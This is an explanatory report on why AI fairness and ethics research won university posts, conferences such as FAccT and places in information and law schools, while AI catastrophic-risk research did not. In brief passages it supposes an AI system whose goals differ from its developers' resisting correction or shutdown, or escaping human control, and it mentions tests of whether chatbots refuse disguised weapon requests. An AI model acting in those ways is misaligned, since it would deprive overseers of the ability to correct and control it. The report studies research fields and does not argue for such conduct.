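# Why AI fairness and ethics research found university homes that AI catastrophic-risk research did not

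## What are the two fields, and what counts as a university home?

Research on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) has developed as two fields, whose researchers have worked apart for most of their history. One field studies unfair, opaque or unaccountable systems, mostly ones that banks, courts, employers and online platforms already use. The other studies whether far more capable systems could cause human extinction, or harm on a comparable scale, and how to prevent it. Researchers in the first field have won professorships in law schools and in information schools, which study people, information and technology together and often grew out of library science. Since 2018 they have also had their own conference, now called FAccT. Research on AI catastrophe began at about the same time or earlier. It has wealthy donors and a growing number of interested professors, but no department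 regularly hires for it, and much of the work happens in companies and non-profits.

The contrast between the two fields is one of degree. Engineers now publish a great deal of safety work at the main machine learning conferences, some of it motivated by concern about catastrophe, and any explanation of the contrast must account for this work.

### Three kinds of research

In this report, "fairness research" means work on the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics of AI systems. Most people who do it call it "AI ethics". *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) also includes bias, equity, justice and explainability in the field, and sorts the scholarship into computational, philosophical and critical work, with a good deal of overlap. A typical question is whether a bank's loan-scoring software turns down creditworthy people from one ethnic group more often than from another,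 and who is accountable if it does. Studying this requires statistics, some law and a fair idea of how the bank's staff use the score. The field also gives unusual weight to the experience of the people these systems affect, though, as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) adds, "with various levels of rigour and success".

Catastrophic-risk research starts from the question of whether developers could still correct or switch off a system that plans better than they do, if its goals turned out to differ from the ones they intended. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this line of thought to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They write that a safety researcher tends to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while an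 ethics researcher blames a whole arrangement of people and machines that perpetuates old inequities.

Technical AI safety is the engineering and experimental work of making AI systems reliable and keeping them in line with human intentions. It overlaps with catastrophic-risk research but is wider. For example, someone can spend years studying whether a chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon still refuses when the user disguises the request, without holding any view about extinction. David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, says the term is broad partly by design. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that people worried about extinction took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, in what he sees as a bid for legitimacy, and stretched it to cover such things as self-driving cars that do not crash. This seems to have partly worked. Krueger's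 fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI *existential* safety researcher.

Some philosophers would drop the boundary between the two fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems should count as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. This may well be the best way to use the term. But they grant that safety researchers often speak and act as though it meant something narrower, and an explanation of who got hired has to use the categories people used when hiring and publishing. *What Is AI Safety?* also gives a good reason to care about such categories: they shape who reads whom, who works with whom and whom outsiders treat as an expert, and their influence grows once journals, funders and departments are organized around them.

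The fields do share problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, coded the abstracts of several thousand papers by the risks they address and found shared concerns about interpretability, weak benchmarks, poor governance and malicious use. Interpretability research tries to understand why a model produces the output it does. Ethics researchers often worry that a rejected applicant gets no explanation, or one that doesn't help them decide what to do next, while safety researchers more often want to understand a model's inner workings so that they can monitor and control it. Both fields also study what happens when a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. Safety papers mostly measure how far its performance falls, while ethics papers examine whether a model that treated groups equally in the laboratory still does so in use. The same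 technical problem can therefore be studied in two separate literatures, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which associates safety research with extinction and fairness research with inequity, found little exchange between them.

### The parts of a university home

A university home is a lasting place for a field in universities, and it has five parts that an outsider can check. The field has permanent posts, and when a holder leaves, the university looks for another specialist in the field. Students can take a doctorate in it. Other specialists review the work at a recognised venue, so a hiring committee from outside the field can judge a candidate. Researchers can renew their funding without depending on one patron's continued interest. Enough students need or want courses in the subject that somebody has to teach them.

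Fairness research has FAccT and a second conference, AIES (2025), which sent a record 748 papers out for review in 2025 and accepted a record 238. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, so they gathered safety papers from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and various individuals. That finding now needs some qualification. The general AI conference AAAI (2025) ran a special track on AI alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the goals people intend, and its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* invited papers for another in 2026. A small alignment conference called ODYSSEY put its 2025 proceedings through paid peer review. The conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has published 58 papers dated July 2026, including a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence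 and a study of AI companies' environmental promises.

The founders of the Alignment Journal started it because they thought alignment research had no standard publication venue. They point out that workshops "do not provide formal publications for career progression", which is a problem for young researchers who want university posts. The journal began inviting submissions in September 2026, with a pooled donor fund paying for its first year. Several of its editors are professors at universities including MIT and Stanford. For now, its scope excludes AI ethics and governance, so it keeps the existing boundary between the two fields.

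The funding evidence is harder to interpret. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that relies on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which draws on grant data, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Both findings can be true, because *A genealogy* counts several countries together and credits the change largely to national institutes such as the UK's. Neither kind of money funds permanent university professorships.

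Universities do not report posts or courses by AI subfield, so the entries below on posts, doctoral training and teaching are judgements rather than counts.

| Part of a home | Fairness research | Catastrophic-risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts | Faculty in information schools and law schools, some in computer science | Individual professors, many in computer science; no department that regularly hires for it |
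| Doctoral training | Inside existing doctoral programmes | Some supervisors in computer science; much early training in donor-funded fellowships |
| Peer-reviewed venue | FAccT and AIES, both founded in 2018 | New and small venues; technical AI safety also appears at general AI conferences |
| Renewable funding | University salaries, plus grants | Donors and companies, with governments more recently |
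| Teaching demand | Ethics teaching in computing, information and law degrees | Strong student interest, little required teaching |

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia is not short of students for it. Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. In the humanities, *Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports a boom in posts for philosophers of AI in an otherwise bleak job market. These philosophers may work on fairness, catastrophic risk or neither, so the boom does not clearly favour either field.

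Catastrophic-risk research has had university institutes, and these count as a home, but for less than a department does. If an institute employs ten researchers on three-year grants, about three posts come up for renewal every year, and each one disappears unless somebody finds new money. The institute therefore has to keep raising money just to stay the same size. If the same ten people worked in a department and had thirty-year careers, one post would fall vacant every three years or so, and the department would normally expect to fill it because there are courses to teach and doctoral students to supervise. An institute also tends to depend on a host department for the right to hire and to award degrees, and the host can lose patience, as happened to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford before it closed in 2024.

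Permanent posts are not perfectly safe either. Harvard paused faculty hiring in 2025, and *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) describes how its science departments got round the freeze. The dean of science wrote to department chairs that searches with an AI theme were their only chance of new positions in the coming year. At least five searches followed, for scientists who will apply AI to their own subjects. Because the dean wrote to department chairs, a field without a department had no chair to receive the letter.

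### Frickel and Gross on how movements succeed

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offer a sociological theory of how new fields gain university homes. They compare intellectual change to political protest, and define a scientific/intellectual movement as an organised effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Both AI fields seem to fit this definition. Fairness researchers told engineers that an accurate system could still be unjust, and catastrophic-risk researchers told them that succeeding at their own project might be fatal. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an organised AI safety community that spreads its ideas through online forums, career programmes and policy advocacy.

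Frickel and Gross offer four propositions, each with "other things being equal" attached.

A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars object to the main intellectual trends of their day, because they can take the risk of dissenting and others listen to them. On this view, the early critics of automated decisions in fairness research should have included senior academics. Catastrophic-risk research, whose early champions included Yudkowsky at a non-profit, should have started slowly and picked up once someone like Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, joined in. However, the proposition is less useful for explaining where movements end up than how they begin.

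Success also depends on access to key resources, which in this theory include jobs, prestige and places to publish as well as money. According to one reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023), a movement's members must eventually occupy secure academic positions if it is to succeed. Catastrophic-risk research ought to have done very well if money is enough, but on this reading we would expect a donor-funded field to grow quickly outside universities and stay small inside them. A fairness field may be poorer, but it can draw on existing posts and journals.

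Frickel and Gross next point to places where members can regularly meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments. Fairness researchers who teach in information schools and law schools meet new doctoral students every year. Catastrophic-risk researchers have found many of their recruits through forums and fellowships. Both fields should therefore grow, but fairness recruits should be more likely to become professors.

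The remaining proposition is that a movement does better when its members frame their ideas in terms that matter to people already in a field. Lawyers have long argued about discrimination and statisticians about error rates, so fairness research should have found listeners in both professions. No established profession specializes in human extinction. If framing matters, the parts of catastrophic-risk research that people can describe as reliability engineering should enter universities first, and the parts that mention extinction should enter late or not at all. *New academic fields as social movements* (2005) similarly argues that a would-be field has to win over the academic establishment partly by keeping to the norms and standards of neighbouring fields. It draws on the history of agricultural chemistry, molecular biology, radio astronomy and artificial intelligence.

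*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* disputes that this amounts to a theory, because Frickel and Gross list conditions that help or hinder a movement but say little about how a given institution or network produced the result in a particular case. The objection is fair. Besides showing that fairness research had friendlier conditions, one would want to identify the hiring decisions, grants or syllabuses through which those conditions had an effect. The theory also groups together emergence, gaining adherents, winning prestige and achieving stability, though a movement may achieve some of these without the others. Catastrophic-risk research plainly has adherents, but whether it is stable inside universities is an open question.

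In July 2014 MIRI, a catastrophic-risk organisation, published an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, which covered the theory's four propositions and its possible uses. Frickel thought the people most likely to use it were academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. The belief that the best new ideas drive science is common but, in Frickel's view, "largely mistaken". A good idea is necessary, but it wins only when its champions "strategically organize support" by building networks and alliances. Frickel's example was climate change, where scientists had the data and the theory, but their opponents organised first and blocked legislation. So at least one group worried about AI catastrophe had heard, a decade before the present boom, that good arguments alone would not get it into universities, though its members may not have agreed or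 wanted to get in.

### What two cases can show

Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies give rich detail about one instance but reveal little about the wider forces at work, and asked for studies that compare movements. Comparing two AI fields only just qualifies, because they differ in whether the harms are already happening, how easily researchers can measure them, how well the subject fits existing disciplines, what reputation its advocates have, where the money comes from and what the researchers themselves wanted. Each of these six possible causes seems to have favored fairness and ethics research. The contrast between the fields is therefore consistent with any one of them or any combination, which makes 63 possible explanations, and more detail about FAccT or MIRI won't reduce that number.

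We can still use the evidence to rank the explanations. Dates help, because a bad reputation cannot explain why departments declined to hire if it developed afterward. Differences within each field help more. Technical AI safety shares many donors and a good many people with catastrophic-risk research, but it has found a place at the main conferences. If sharing those donors or people were enough to exclude a subject, technical AI safety should have been excluded too.

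## How did a fairness workshop become the FAccT conference?

On 12 December 2014, Solon Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt held a one-day workshop in Montréal called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. It was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. In the workshop abstract, the organisers cited a White House review of big data from the same year and turned its concerns into questions that a computer science graduate student could have started work on. They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as good and bad credit risks, can stay accurate without discriminating. They also asked which mathematical definitions of fairness are meaningful and whether an outsider can test a system's compliance with a policy.

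The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had left an industry job in 2011 to study such questions, when as far as she knew nobody else was interested. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she was delighted to find people from law, computer science and policy in one room. Michael Tschantz described an experiment in which Google showed simulated male users far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 than it showed otherwise identical female users. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups in Washington.

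A workshop was an easy way to begin, because the organisers could use the parent conference's building and attract much of its audience. It did less for a young researcher's CV, for the reason the Alignment Journal's founders now give.

FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* invited researchers to its third workshop, in New York in November 2016, and the fifth took place in Stockholm in July 2018. Other researchers started sister workshops on language processing, data transparency and, with FATREC in 2017, recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users.

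### The first conference

The organisers gave the subject its own conference on 23 and 24 February 2018, at New York University's law school. They called it FAT*, with the asterisk as a wildcard for whatever followed "FAT" in the workshops' names. In a press release, they announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and said they expected over 450 attendees. In their call for the following year's conference, they reported that the 2018 event had sold out, with 450 attendees, and that they had accepted 25% of submissions, which implies about 70 submissions.

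The 25% acceptance rate mattered to young computer scientists because many of the field's main results appear at conferences rather than in journals, and hiring committees often take a low rate as a rough sign of quality. The organisers evidently understood this, since they advertised the rate again in the FAT* call for 2020. The 2018 papers also appeared in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, a series computer scientists already knew.

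Many of the same people took part in both the workshop and the conference. Besides Barocas, who became general chair, at least seven people whose work featured at the 2014 workshop appear on FAccT's list of chairs and reviewers for 2018. Barocas and Sorelle Friedler, one of the two programme chairs, were still assistant professors. Their junior rank fits only loosely with Frickel and Gross's proposition that high-status scholars start new movements, though the reviewers included established computer scientists such as Jon Kleinberg.

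FAT* can't have created the first university jobs in fairness research, because Barocas already had a post at Cornell, Friedler had one at Haverford College, and the reviewers included faculty from law and information schools. But it could make later jobs easier to get by giving candidates a publication that people outside the field could recognise.

Sebastian Benthall, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's School of Information, wrote in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that anyone who thought the event was a computer science conference "would be half right". The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor who gave a philosophical account of why discrimination is wrong. But Benthall saw a strong tendency to turn ethics into mathematics, and worried that well-meaning people were looking for technical fixes to social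 and economic problems. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial analysis worked worst on darker-skinned women, and reported that some of the companies had since improved their products. Some of the audience saw the improvements as a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate better surveillance.

### Joining the ACM and making room for other disciplines

In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. From then on, accepted papers went into the ACM's Digital Library, so computer science departments could treat them like papers from other ACM conferences.

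This was less useful to a lawyer or a sociologist, whose colleagues mostly count journal articles and books. A journal may also refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. In 2019 the FAT* organisers therefore let authors choose between "archival" papers, which were published in full, and "non-archival" ones, which appeared only as abstracts. Reviewers applied the same standards to both and did not know which was which. A sociologist could present a paper, hear what computer scientists thought of it and still send it to a sociology journal. Few authors now choose the non-archival option. At FAccT (2025), only 11 of the 218 accepted papers were non-archival.

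The larger change came in Barcelona in January 2020, when the FAT* organisers gave law its own track and social sciences and humanities another, alongside computer science, practice and education. Law had shared one of six tracks with policy and social science in 2018, and one of eight with policy and the humanities in 2019. Specialists in each track reviewed its papers, and if they liked a paper, someone from a different track reviewed it too. A doctoral student in law could therefore get a review from lawyers that a law school would respect, and then learn whether a computer scientist could follow the argument.

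FAT* 2020 also opened with a doctoral consortium, a morning session for doctoral students, and the organisers have held one again in several later years. At such sessions, students typically present their thesis plans and get advice from senior researchers at other universities. This especially helps students when nobody else in their department works on the subject.

The conference became FAccT immediately after Barcelona. Its organisers say they changed the name "to support greater inclusion", after a year-long process in which they consulted the community.

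In its strategic plan, FAccT (2019) aimed to be a top-tier venue and a "home" both for computer scientists and for people from the other disciplines the subject needs. The leadership favoured a "big tent", but required problems to be "realistic over the near-term" and excluded "purely hypothetical sociotechnical problems". Most papers on how a future AI might escape human control would not have met this requirement in 2019. A study of whether today's chatbots refuse dangerous requests might meet it, if its authors engaged seriously with the social side of the problem. The rule therefore excluded much of catastrophic-risk research but not all of technical AI safety. It is hard to tell how many papers it kept away, because the people who might have written them may not have wanted to publish there.

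The leadership left room to revise these limits "explicitly and with great care". FAccT's website still presents the 2019 plan as one of the conference's two guiding documents.

### The conference in 2026

FAccT returned to Montréal, where the workshop had begun, from 25 to 28 June 2026. It received a record 985 full papers (FAccT, 2026), about fourteen times the implied figure for 2018.

| Year | Full papers submitted | Papers accepted | Acceptance rate |
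|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 70 (implied) | 17 | 25% |
| 2020 | almost 300 | 69 | about 23% |
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The FAT* organisers gave the submission figure for 2020, and the accepted papers for that year are those listed in the printed programme. The chairs reported on papers and reviewers for 2025 and 2026 but gave no attendance figures to compare with the 450 people who attended in 2018.

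The acceptance rate rose in 2026 partly because the chairs borrowed a practice from journals. They accepted 109 papers outright and invited revisions of another 304, to be resubmitted within three and a half weeks. They then accepted 216 of the 304. The chance to revise can spare a doctoral student close to the job market a year's wait for the next conference. It also makes more work for reviewers, whose numbers fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 while submissions grew by 21%.

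FAccT is still a medium-sized conference by computer science standards. CHI, the ACM's conference on human-computer interaction, received 6,730 papers for 2026, nearly seven times as many, and accepted about a quarter of them. If hiring committees do look at acceptance rates, FAccT's 33% could eventually make its papers count for a little less. The chairs attribute the increase in the acceptance rate to good submissions and the new chance to revise.

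Evidence that the conference has led to jobs is mostly indirect. The conference puts doctoral students in the same building as professors from several kinds of school, some of whom will sit on hiring committees. Hongsup Shin, who attended the first three conferences, asked in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* for easier ways for newcomers to meet people, and complained that eight-minute talks full of equations did not help disciplines understand each other. The UT Austin School of Information (2026) publicised its professors' and students' work at the Montréal meeting and called FAccT the leading interdisciplinary venue for such research. A school that advertises its FAccT papers presumably also gives job candidates some credit for theirs.

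### Who came in the early years, and what they thought of it

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the early conference. It classifies all 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021, of which 186 were full-length, by topic, method and discipline. It also reports on a questionnaire emailed to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, which received 60 replies.

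Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, compared with 26% each for accountability and transparency (a paper could have several topics). Most of the fairness papers concerned unequal outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Work on accountability dealt mostly with technical audits and industry standards, and rarely with regulation. "Long-term impact" was a topic in 17% of the papers, but the most common subject in that category was trust and disinformation, so it contained little catastrophic-risk research.

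The coders classed about 61% of the papers as science or engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or arts, and 10% as legal. Researchers using existing data often chose the same few datasets, including one on income and one from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A statistical analysis of the words in the full-length papers found that fairness and machine learning dominated, although legal, social and ethical work had grown over the four years.

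Even with separate tracks, legal scholars appear to have kept a modest share of FAccT's much bigger programme. In 2026, law and policy was the main area of 30 of the 325 accepted papers, or about 9%, while evaluation was the largest area, with 115. Laufer and colleagues used different categories, so the comparison with their figures is rough.

The people who answered the questionnaire had a similar mix of backgrounds. Three quarters reported expertise in science or engineering, 39% reported it in the humanities, social sciences or arts, and some reported both. They thought the conference had exposed its members to other disciplines, rating this 3.95 out of 5 on average. They were less sure that having reviewers from many disciplines had improved peer review, rating that 3.11.

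Their complaints conflicted. Some thought FAccT too technical, too American and too ready to patch systems that nobody should have built. Others had heard people speak of engineers "with true disdain", or felt that the conference had become almost entirely about criticism. Several worried about the influence of technology companies. Respondents also worried that being associated with the conference could put junior researchers at risk, and that a separate venue would isolate people who cared about values from the rest of computer science. These last two worries suggest that even a successful new venue did not look like a safe career choice to everyone in it.

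With a 6.5% response rate, the survey's percentages can't be trusted very far. Of the 918 people contacted, 44 said they had scientific or engineering expertise and 858 did not reply, so the true share could in principle be anywhere between 5% and 98%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the usual margins of error account only for chance in a random sample, and these respondents selected themselves. The mailing list also left out people whose papers the conference had rejected, unless they had taken part in some other way, so the middling score for peer review may be too high.

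The complaints are more useful than the percentages, because sixty replies are enough to show that a grievance exists but not how common it is. Some of the complaints also have support from elsewhere. For example, the 2025 programme chairs wrote that a cohesive review process across disciplines "remains a challenge", and that FAccT's style of review is typical of computer science but less common in the other disciplines. The findings about the papers don't depend on the response rate, but they do depend on the coders' judgement. Laufer and colleagues also acknowledge that they began the study convinced the conference needed more variety.

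Later studies support some of this. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reviewed more than 1,500 papers from across the field and noted that many propose a new method for reducing bias in classification and test it on the COMPAS data, among other datasets. The preference for quantitative work on fairness therefore extended beyond FAccT.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) gives some support to the charge of insularity. Among papers on equity up to September 2023, the review found 538 scholars publishing in human-computer interaction venues and 311 in fairness venues, but only six who had published in both. That overlap is small for neighbouring fields, even allowing for researchers who published in both on other subjects.

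## Why did information schools and law schools take in fairness research?

FAT* could make a young researcher's work easier to judge, but a university still needed a vacancy and a reason to fill it with someone who studied unfair software. Solon Barocas, who co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop, wrote probably the best-known early law article on the subject with Andrew Selbst, an electrical engineer who had become a lawyer. Barocas's university post is in information science at Cornell, and Selbst's is at UCLA's law school. Both universities already had departments that taught neighbouring subjects and had faculty who could judge this kind of work, so neither had to found a new one for them.

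### Schools that already hired from everywhere

Many information schools, or "iSchools", are former library schools. American universities closed a number of library programmes in the 1980s, which gave those that remained good reason to show that their subject extended beyond libraries. Zuo, Zhao and Eichmann's *The State and Evolution of U.S. iSchools* traces the movement to 1988, when schools at Pittsburgh, Syracuse and Drexel formed a "Gang of Three". By 2015 the movement had 65 members worldwide, some of which, like Georgia Tech's school, had never taught library science.

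Information schools hire across disciplines because their research questions require it. Finding out why people trust one search result more than another, for example, takes some knowledge of computing, psychology and what the searchers wanted. Zuo and colleagues looked up the doctorates of 703 professors at 27 of these schools in the US in about 2015, and grouped law with the social and behavioural sciences.

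| Field of doctorate | All 27 schools | Michigan | Texas | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 30% | 28% | 16% | 84% |
| Information | 19% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Library science | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0% |
| Management and policy | 10% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 8% | 17% | 16% | 0% |
| Humanities | 6% | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| Other | 13% | 8% | 16% | 7% |

Washington, Michigan and Texas had the most even mixtures, although the Texas percentages imply only 19 professors, so one appointment would change them noticeably. Most of Georgia Tech's professors were computer scientists, so the name "information school" does not guarantee an even mixture.

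A candidate who had trained in computer science and interviewed judges about risk scores would have looked odd to many departments. At Michigan's information school, the hiring committee could easily have included a computer scientist, a psychologist and an economist, and the rest of the faculty was just as mixed. Information schools were also used to both journal articles and conference papers. Of the 26,491 papers that Zuo and colleagues collected, 51% had appeared in journals and 40% in conference proceedings. So an information school was unlikely to dismiss a paper because it appeared at FAT* or in a law review.

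These schools had also begun to hire each other's graduates. About 27% of their assistant professors had doctorates in information, compared with 15% of their senior colleagues. This helps a doctoral student who writes a thesis on biased hiring software in one information school and wants a job in another. It is less favorable to candidates from other fields, because the assistant professors came from a narrower range of disciplines than the senior ones.

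LIS Forward's *Ensuring a Vibrant Future for LIS in iSchools* (2023), a position paper by professors at seven information schools, warns that the schools' expansion into other disciplines could dilute teaching and research on libraries, their original subject. *How Disciplinary Partnerships Shape Research Landscape in U.S. Library and Information Science* (2026) describes schools that have joined with computer science, communication or education units, and notes that these arrangements influence whom the schools recruit. A fairness researcher's job prospects may therefore depend a good deal on which unit the university chose to combine with its information school.

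### Older research on values in computing

Researchers in information schools had been studying the social side of computing long before the first fairness workshops. Rob Kling, who moved to Indiana University's library and information science school in the 1990s, promoted "social informatics", the study of how computer systems and the organisations that use them affect each other. A researcher in this tradition might ask why the same record system saves time in one hospital and wastes it in another. Fairness research raises similar questions, such as why judges in one county follow a risk score that judges in the next county ignore.

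In 1996 Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", which called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. The paper described three sources of bias. Bias can come from prejudices that already exist in society or in the designers' minds. It can come from technical limits, as when an airline booking screen has room for only a few flights and the airline at the top gets most of the business. It can also emerge in use, when the users differ from the ones the designers expected. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions would be biased in a district where many people cannot read, and nobody could discover this by inspecting the machine alone.

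Friedman later developed value sensitive design, a method for considering human values while building a system, and then joined the University of Washington's Information School. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) explains that researchers in value sensitive design and the related "values in design" programme combine criticism with engineering by identifying the values in an existing system and working out how to build in different ones. Some critics thought these researchers treated values as too stable and universal. But by then an information school could treat fairness questions as ordinary design research.

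This work led fairly directly to fairness research. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, reviewed a 2014 draft of Barocas and Selbst's article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend work they like. He saw the draft as bringing together two traditions, the philosophical scholarship that Nissenbaum led at New York University and the more technical work around Ed Felten at Princeton. Felten had also spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop.

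"Bias in Computer Systems" appeared 18 years before that workshop, which helps to show that the fit was real and that information schools did not invent a tradition to justify hiring fairness researchers. But the tradition can't explain why the field grew when it did, since the field did not boom for most of those 18 years. More plausibly, the spread of machine learning created the interest, and the older tradition influenced where the interested people found work.

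### What law schools could offer

Law professors also had most of what they needed in anti-discrimination law, privacy law and the doctrine of due process, which normally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before taking away something they are entitled to. Danielle Citron's 2008 article "Technological Due Process" applied that doctrine to software. If a state's computer wrongly cuts off someone's benefits and nobody can explain why, a hearing would probably achieve little.

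Many later articles have a similar plan. The author takes an existing law, finds a technology its drafters did not foresee and proposes a repair. For example, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* describes a 2018 article about US credit law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, from the 1970s, lets borrowers see the loan histories that lenders traditionally relied on, but lenders may now use browsing records or social media profiles too. The article suggested borrowing from European data protection law, which covers personal information in any industry. A law school's appointments committee can judge this sort of argument without knowing how to train a model.

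Law reviews were a convenient place to publish fairness research. Barocas and Selbst's article fills 62 pages of the *California Law Review*, whereas machine learning conferences at the time typically allowed about eight pages of main text, which is enough for a theorem and some experiments but not for a review of employment discrimination doctrine. Students edit most American law reviews and choose many of the articles, so work on a new subject can be published before there are enough specialists to referee it, but mistakes about computing can also get into print more easily.

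Hiring fairness researchers was easier to justify because they could teach existing courses. A law school needs people to teach employment discrimination, privacy and civil procedure, regardless of any interest in algorithms. Someone who writes about hiring software can teach one or more of these courses, so the school would still need them if the new subject didn't last.

### Barocas and Selbst's argument

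*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explains how an employer could discriminate through data mining (the search for useful patterns in large datasets) without anyone intending it.

Suppose a company trains a program on records of its past employees to pick out good applicants. It must first decide what "good" means. If it defines good employees as those who stayed for at least five years, and women used to leave early because managers treated them badly, the program will learn to prefer men. If the program learns from managers' old hiring decisions instead, it will learn their prejudices along with their good judgement. It may also make more mistakes about groups that seldom appear in the records, or rely on crude information such as the reputation of an applicant's college.

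Deleting race and sex from the data does not solve this, because other facts can stand in for them. Barocas (2019) calls these facts "redundant encodings" in his lecture slides, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. A postcode may help predict whether someone will arrive on time, but it may also reveal quite a lot about their race. There is no obvious point at which the correlation with race becomes strong enough to rule out using the postcode. An employer who does want to discriminate can take advantage of this and blame the data.

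Barocas and Selbst then ask what a court would do under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination. Disparate treatment, which usually concerns intentional discrimination, will not cover most of these cases. Disparate impact looks more promising because it covers neutral rules that burden one group more than another. But the employer can answer that the rule is job-related and a business necessity. The worker can then win only by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

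The purpose of data mining in hiring is to find facts that predict how well people will do the job, so an employer who uses it competently has a defence against a discrimination claim. The law might therefore permit a program whose predictions are accurate only because of past discrimination.

Reform is also difficult because an engineer might need to take race into account to correct the program. People who think anti-discrimination law exists to stop classification by race (the "anticlassification" view) will object to that, while those who think the law should improve the position of subordinated groups ("antisubordination") may insist on it. Barocas and Selbst conclude in their abstract that reform will be hard technically, legally and politically, and that it will require "a wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination and fairness mean.

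The article gave lawyers an unsolved problem in a doctrine they already taught, and gave computer scientists a list of the stages at which bias can enter a program. Grimmelmann thought the combination of anti-discrimination law and data mining "ideal", because both concern patterns that emerge from many individual acts. Barocas and Selbst also addressed an audience outside academia, submitting a statement to the federal employment regulator while the article was still forthcoming.

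### Turning the four-fifths rule into a formula

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma for some jobs. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that the requirement kept a disproportionate number of Black employees from promotion and had little to do with job performance. If the company had shown that the diploma was necessary, the disparity would have been lawful.

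Federal regulators later adopted a rule of thumb for spotting cases worth a closer look. They compare each group's selection rate with the rate of the most successful group, and if the ratio is below four-fifths, they treat it as a sign of adverse impact. Say a company hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the ratio is

40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67,

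which is below 0.8. With 60 men hired, the company would have needed to hire at least 48 women to pass.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) wrote this rule as a formula that can be applied to any dataset with two groups and a yes-or-no decision. The paper notes that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, and that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula". But computer scientists needed a formula, and with this one they could calculate the ratio for a program, change the program and calculate it again.

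They also found a way to check for the problem without seeing the employer's program. In the example above, you could try to guess each applicant's sex from the hiring decision. If you guess that everyone hired is a man and everyone rejected is a woman, you will be wrong about 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women, an average error of 40%. Tossing a coin would give an average error of 50%, so the decisions contain some information about sex.

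Feldman and colleagues proved that the same is true whenever a program fails the four-fifths rule. If it selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, someone can guess group membership with an average error of at most

1/2 − β/8.

In the example β is 0.4, so the limit is 45%, and the 40% error is below it. Suppose an auditor has the applicants' education and work histories, and no method can guess their sex from these with an average error of 45% or less. Then no program that uses only this information and selects 40% of the women can fail the rule. Feldman and colleagues then altered datasets to make group membership hard to guess, while trying to keep the information an employer would legitimately want.

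A computer science student could work on this without reading much case law. That helped recruitment a great deal, but it also caused the clearest mismatch between the two disciplines.

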